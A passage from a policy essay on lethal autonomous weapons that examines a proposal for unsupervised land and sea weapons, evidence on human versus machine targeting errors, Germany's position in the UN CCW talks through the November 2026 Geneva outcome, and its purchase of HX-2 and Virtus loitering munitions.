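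The lower end of the Afghan range comes from CNA, whose claim is narrower than Werner's. It covers only casualties caused by American forces, and casualties normally include the wounded. In one of CNA's examples, troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. But CNA also describes how the international force in Afghanistan changed its procedures from 2009, for instance by establishing what normal civilian life in an area looked like before planning an operation. The available data suggest that this reduced civilian casualties with no apparent harm to the missions. Better procedures can evidently improve human performance even if individual soldiers remain just as fallible.

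The Lavender figure comes from anonymous Israeli intelligence sources. One of the two works Werner cites for it appeared in November 2023, four months before +972 Magazine first revealed the details of the system. The magazine's report, quoted in Longreads' *Lavender, the AI Machine Directing Israel’s Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024), gives an error rate of about 10 per cent. Nover writes in *Israel’s lethal AI* that Lavender identified 37,000 potential targets, so a 10 per cent error rate would mean it wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

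The army did not necessarily attack all of them, but the error rate does not include bystanders who died in strikes on correctly marked men. Above all, Werner gives no figure for how often Israeli analysts chose the wrong person without Lavender, and his comparison is worth little without one.

Lavender is not a level 3 weapon either, because it advised officers, who authorised the bombing. One source told the magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was male. The thorough checking that Klaus called for might catch some of the errors that such a brief review misses. Werner could reply that the brief review adds nothing and could be dropped, and Heller says that we want humans out of the loop if we can trust the weapons, but dropping the review would not correct the errors.

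### How anyone could tell that machines do better

On land, Werner's rule depends entirely on comparing machines with humans, but he does not say how to make the comparison. He believes software can learn to tell soldiers from civilians because the law relies on visible signs, such as a uniform or the act of surrendering, and does not require knowing what anyone is thinking. Bo disagrees, arguing that the law requires judging the context as well as recognising objects. Werner concedes that machines still have fundamental difficulties with judging proportionality. A weapon acting alone in an inhabited town would have to make such judgements constantly.

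CNA suggests counting how often autonomous weapons hit people or things that nobody meant to attack, and comparing the rate with that of other weapons. This measures results, which can differ from compliance with rules. CNA cites a study in which self-driving cars crashed five times as often as conventional ones without ever being at fault. They followed the traffic rules but failed to anticipate bad human driving. Likewise, a weapon that stays within the law would pass Werner's test, but it could still fail CNA's by killing more civilians than cautious soldiers, who sometimes hold their fire when the law would let them shoot.

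A fair comparison would also need many trials, because serious mistakes are rare. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon makes fewer than one such mistake in 1,000 attacks, testers would need about 3,000 realistic trials in a row without one. Bo points out that good results in one setting may not carry over to another, and she asks how anyone can make the comparison when statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. An enemy will also try to create situations the testers did not think of. *Ethik und Militär*'s article *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* rejects a direct comparison of human and machine reliability, because so much depends on who uses the weapon and in what circumstances.

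Heller would compare machines with soldiers one combat situation at a time. He thinks machines may well outperform soldiers in the air and at sea in the near future, but that in close combat in dense cities they could take decades to do so, or might never succeed. This fits Werner's division between land and the other areas. Judging each situation separately would also let a state approve a weapon for one task without approving it for others.

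Proportionality is harder to test because there is no correct answer to score the machine against. Testers could only compare its judgements with those of experienced commanders and lawyers. They might usefully find that it agrees with these experts more often than an exhausted lieutenant does, but humans would still have set the standard.

Werner nevertheless wants the Bundeswehr to signal to industry now that it needs lawful level 3 weapons, so that companies develop them. Germany could then own weapons able to fight on land without human supervision before anyone has shown that they should be used that way. Until someone shows this, the force in his Baltic scenario would have to stop attacking once both links to its human supervisors had failed, even though its autonomy would be most useful then.

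## The German government's position: the UN talks and the purchase of attack drones

Werner wants the Bundeswehr to tell industry that it needs weapons able to fight without supervision. The German government has told other states for years that it wants to outlaw fully autonomous weapons, but it has worded its proposed ban so narrowly that the ban probably would not cover the weapon Werner has in mind.

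Germany has pursued the ban through the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Most of the detailed work takes place in a CCW group of government experts. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

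### From a declaration to a ban

In 2017 France and Germany proposed a political declaration that would have publicly committed states to human control over lethal force without legally binding them. This put them in the middle of the European range, between Austria, which called for a ban, and Britain, which opposed any regulation, according to the European Leadership Network's *Challenges of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

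France strongly influenced Germany's choice. ECFR's *Débat en Allemagne et en Europe sur les « robots tueurs »* explains that Germany wanted a common position with France, which was unwilling to support a full ban, and that the two governments presented the declaration as a first step. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, criticised Germany for going along with France's reluctance.

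The governing parties used stronger language at home. In their 2018 coalition agreement, the Christian Democrats and the SPD rejected autonomous weapons removed from human control and said they wanted a worldwide *Ächtung* of them. The German word can mean a legal ban or only a public condemnation, so a minister could promise *Ächtung* in Berlin and negotiate a non-binding declaration in Geneva without contradiction.

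The CCW's expert group agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019. Under these principles, humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. A declaration published with the *Guiding Principles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* called for states to apply them worldwide and develop them into a comprehensive framework.

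France and Germany's *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021) proposed that states commit themselves not to develop, buy or use fully autonomous lethal weapons "operating completely outside human chain of command and control". Two months later, the coalition agreement between the SPD, the Greens and the Free Democrats similarly rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are "vollständig" (completely) removed from human control. The 2018 coalition agreement did not contain the word "vollständig". In 2025 the Christian Democrats and the SPD, governing together again, named AI and unmanned systems, including armed ones, among the technologies they wanted the Bundeswehr to introduce.

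### The two tiers

In August 2022 Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) put forward the fullest version of what diplomats call the two-tier approach. States would outlaw fully autonomous lethal weapons operating "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command" and regulate all other lethal weapons with autonomous functions.

The first tier would change little. The seven governments hold that existing law already prohibits any weapon that cannot comply with it, and they conclude that weapons completely outside human control are also unlawful. Their ban would mostly confirm this and oblige each state to act on it domestically.

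Most of the requirements are in the second tier. States would have to review the legality of each weapon and test its reliability. Commanders and operators would need to understand the weapon well enough to predict its behaviour and explain it afterwards. Before a mission, people would set its objective, target types and limits in space and time. During use, they would judge whether an attack complies with the law of war and "thus take critical decisions over the use of force". They would also approve any substantial change to the mission, have communication links and be able to switch the weapon off if necessary, "unless technically not feasible".

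The second tier also requires that people remain responsible throughout a weapon's life. The seven governments proposed that the preamble call for a balance between humanitarian concerns and access to technologies that also have civilian uses. They did not discuss a ban on all weapons that select their own targets. Such a ban could have covered air defences that already protect ships and bases.

Germany (2024) restated the aim in its own paper, calling it paramount that states develop and use any weapon only "within a framework of human control". It promised to keep working for an effective prohibition of fully autonomous weapons and for regulation of other autonomous weapons, and described the CCW as uniquely suited to this. An argument for the CCW is that Russia and the United States belong to it, and a treaty without them would not restrain the armies that worry Germany most, but either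 country can veto the result.

Austria had meanwhile taken the subject to the UN General Assembly, where states vote and none has a veto. Germany congratulated Austria on the broad support for its 2024 resolution, but also welcomed the resolution's emphasis on the CCW's expert group as the central forum. In its *Statement on Conventional Weapons* of October 2025, Germany's mission to the UN (2025) asked all members of the group to work towards fulfilling its mandate, but did not repeat the call for a prohibition.

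### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The expert group's mandate was to formulate elements of an "instrument" without prejudging whether it would be binding. By December 2025 the group had provisionally agreed on a description of the weapons concerned. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes them as combinations of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. This covers far more weapons than Germany wants to ban and would include the Harpy.

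The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. By then the text had been significantly watered down, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Rohrbach's *Maschine am Abzug* (2026) reports that American and Russian objections led negotiators to remove references to ethical standards and human rights. Passages on applying existing law were weakened or removed, including on when a state must review a weapon again, for instance after a software update. The negotiators also deleted a requirement that a human check targets generated by AI.

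The deleted requirement would have covered some of the advisory software that worries Klaus more than autonomous weapons do.

But support for a treaty had grown. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate from the group's text, and a year later more than 70 states supported doing so, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Peru, which chaired the responsible committee, proposed drafting a new protocol to the CCW by 2028. A protocol would bind the states that joined it.

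The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide. Russia at first blocked all formal sessions by refusing to adopt the agenda. It demanded tight limits on the right of the EU and other observers to speak. Britain, Israel, Belarus and the United States also had reservations about committing to a binding treaty, according to the dpa report *Regeln für Killerroboter* in the Pforzheimer-Zeitung (2026). Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said some people were hiding behind Russia.

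The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Government experts have until 2028 to work out rules, but the parties left open whether these will be legally binding. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, quotes the mandate as asking states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, which goes further than collecting possible elements of one. But consensus also lets every government keep its veto, so the states that blocked a commitment to a treaty in 2026 can still block a treaty in 2028.

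Before the conference, Germany had called for a legally binding treaty that would prohibit weapons completely removed from human control and impose conditions on others. This went further than the 2017 declaration. During the talks, however, the German delegation made clear that it would accept less rather than block consensus. Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among the seven states that led the push for a binding treaty within a year, but Germany was not.

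A firmer German position would hardly have changed the outcome of the CCW talks. Germany's willingness to negotiate elsewhere would have mattered more. States that failed to get comprehensive bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions through the CCW concluded separate treaties without the countries that objected. Germany joined both treaties. In their 2025 speech, its diplomats called them essential and regretted that states had announced withdrawals from the mine treaty because of Russia's war. States could also withdraw from a treaty on autonomous weapons if they came to think that such weapons gave their enemies a decisive advantage.

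### Critics on both sides

Thomas Küchenmeister, who speaks for the campaign against killer robots in Germany, called the Geneva mandate "wachsweich" (soft as wax). He said it would let the arms race continue unchecked, and that human control barely exists when soldiers have only seconds to check whether an AI's proposal respects the law. His complaint about time also applies to Germany's proposal, because the seven governments called for human judgement but set no minimum time for it. An operator could satisfy a loosely worded rule by glancing at a screen.

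Other critics have asked the government to define "human control". In *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for SWP, a Berlin research institute that advises the government and the Bundestag, Dahlmann and Dickow (2019) argued that Germany should do this first, for example in a defence ministry strategy document. They considered the definition necessary for Germany to live up to its call for outlawing these weapons. The working papers of 2021 and 2022 partly meet this demand by listing what humans must be able to do at each stage. However, they do not specify the minimum that counts as human control, which determines whether a weapon falls under the ban.

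Dahlmann and Dickow also think that a machine violates its victims' dignity because it does not understand what it means to kill a person, and that technical improvements cannot solve this. Anyone who accepts this argument would have to support a wider ban than Germany's, because a weapon that a commander has sent into a defined area lacks this understanding just as much as one that nobody commands.

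Others fear that restraint will cause Germany to lose a war. Werner contrasts the Bundeswehr's cautious use of AI with the aim of the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, to have the forces ready for war by 2029. A treaty might also bind Germany while Russia stayed outside it. The government can reply that it has proposed to ban only weapons under no one's control, which are of little use to a general. The second tier would permit the rest, subject to conditions. This largely answers the military objection, but it strengthens the campaigners' suspicion that Germany wants to ban something no army intends to buy.

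### The attack drones

Germany's purchases show which kinds of autonomy it wants to keep. Werner counts the decision to equip units with loitering munitions among the Bundeswehr's first AI projects. In February 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee approved first orders worth more than €500 million in total for two of these drones, the HX-2 and the Virtus. The HX-2 is made by Helsing and the Virtus by Stark, both young German companies.

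Helsing advertises that the HX-2 can search for, recognise and attack targets without a signal or a continuous data connection. It also promises that a human operator will stay in or on the loop for all critical decisions. Nobody can supervise a drone that has no connection, so both claims can be true only if the operator makes the critical decision before the connection fails.

How much that decision covers depends on what the operator does. If the operator marks a tank on the screen and the enemy then jams the link, the drone finds the same tank again and dives into it. A person has chosen that target, much as a soldier firing a guided missile does, and the main risk is that civilians arrive in the last few seconds. If the operator has approved only "tanks in this valley" when the link fails, the drone has to identify the tanks and select which one to hit. It then operates at Werner's level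 3 for the rest of the flight, even if the operator watched the first half.

The same drone could be used in both cases with different settings, so the purchase alone does not show which of them Germany will allow. That will depend on the orders the Bundeswehr gives its drone crews. Under the 2022 proposal, Germany could lawfully allow either if it met the conditions of the second tier.

### Would the ban cover Werner's weapon?

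In Werner's Baltic scenario, a commander sends machines into a kill box, where they keep attacking even if all links to their supervisors fail. Nobody then controls the individual attacks, but a human has chosen the area, given the order and set the rules for targets, and the machines are still carrying out that order. They are therefore not "completely" outside human control, and they remain within a chain of command. On the ordinary reading of the German wording, they belong in the regulated tier.

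Without "completely", the answer would be open to dispute. A critic could say that the machines leave human control as soon as nobody can stop them, and the government would have to argue that a commander's earlier instructions still count as control. The seven governments also put "and" between human control and a responsible chain of command, so the ban seems to apply only if a weapon operates outside both. With "or", it would apply if either was missing.

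After passing the first tier, Werner's weapon must still meet the conditions of the second. The kill box limits where it can operate, and the commander could also limit how long. The predictability condition is harder to meet. The seven governments want humans to have sufficient assurance "at all times" that a weapon will act foreseeably, while Werner himself warns that AI can do things its developers never intended. A weapon that kept learning during its mission would probably fail this condition.

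The requirement that humans judge each attack could also rule out the weapon, depending on what counts as an attack. If the whole mission is one attack, the commander can judge it before launch, but if every strike on a vehicle is a separate attack, no human judges the later ones. The governments did not settle which reading applies, and the question matters most where civilians may enter the kill box after launch.

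Humans must also be able to deactivate the weapon "unless technically not feasible". A government could argue that jamming makes deactivation infeasible, and the exception would then apply when people most needed to stop the weapon. A stricter reading would limit the exception to weapons that cannot carry a suitable link, such as some torpedoes. In their 2021 outline, France and Germany had also mentioned mechanisms by which a weapon could deactivate or destroy itself if it overstepped its mission. These would suit a weapon that has lost contact, but the 2022 list omits them and mentions only "appropriate safeguards".

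Werner's rule and the German proposal differ most clearly when operators can communicate with the weapon. Werner would let the navy leave a weapon in a closed-off sea area unsupervised, even with a good radio link, if supervising it brought no significant advantage. The 2022 proposal would still require the navy to be able to switch the weapon off, because this is feasible, and to keep it under "appropriate human control" throughout. The seven governments behind the proposal therefore require human control even where nobody can show that it improves results, which Werner does not.

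On land, Werner is in one respect stricter than the seven governments. He would allow level 3 there only once machines comply with the law of war better than humans do. The governments also require compliance, but they don't require machines to do better than soldiers.

Removing "completely" from the German proposal would affect more than the force Werner imagines. A loitering munition that has lost its data link but still selects a target from among the tanks in a valley would be open to the same challenge. Germany has ordered a drone whose maker advertises that it can search for targets without a connection.
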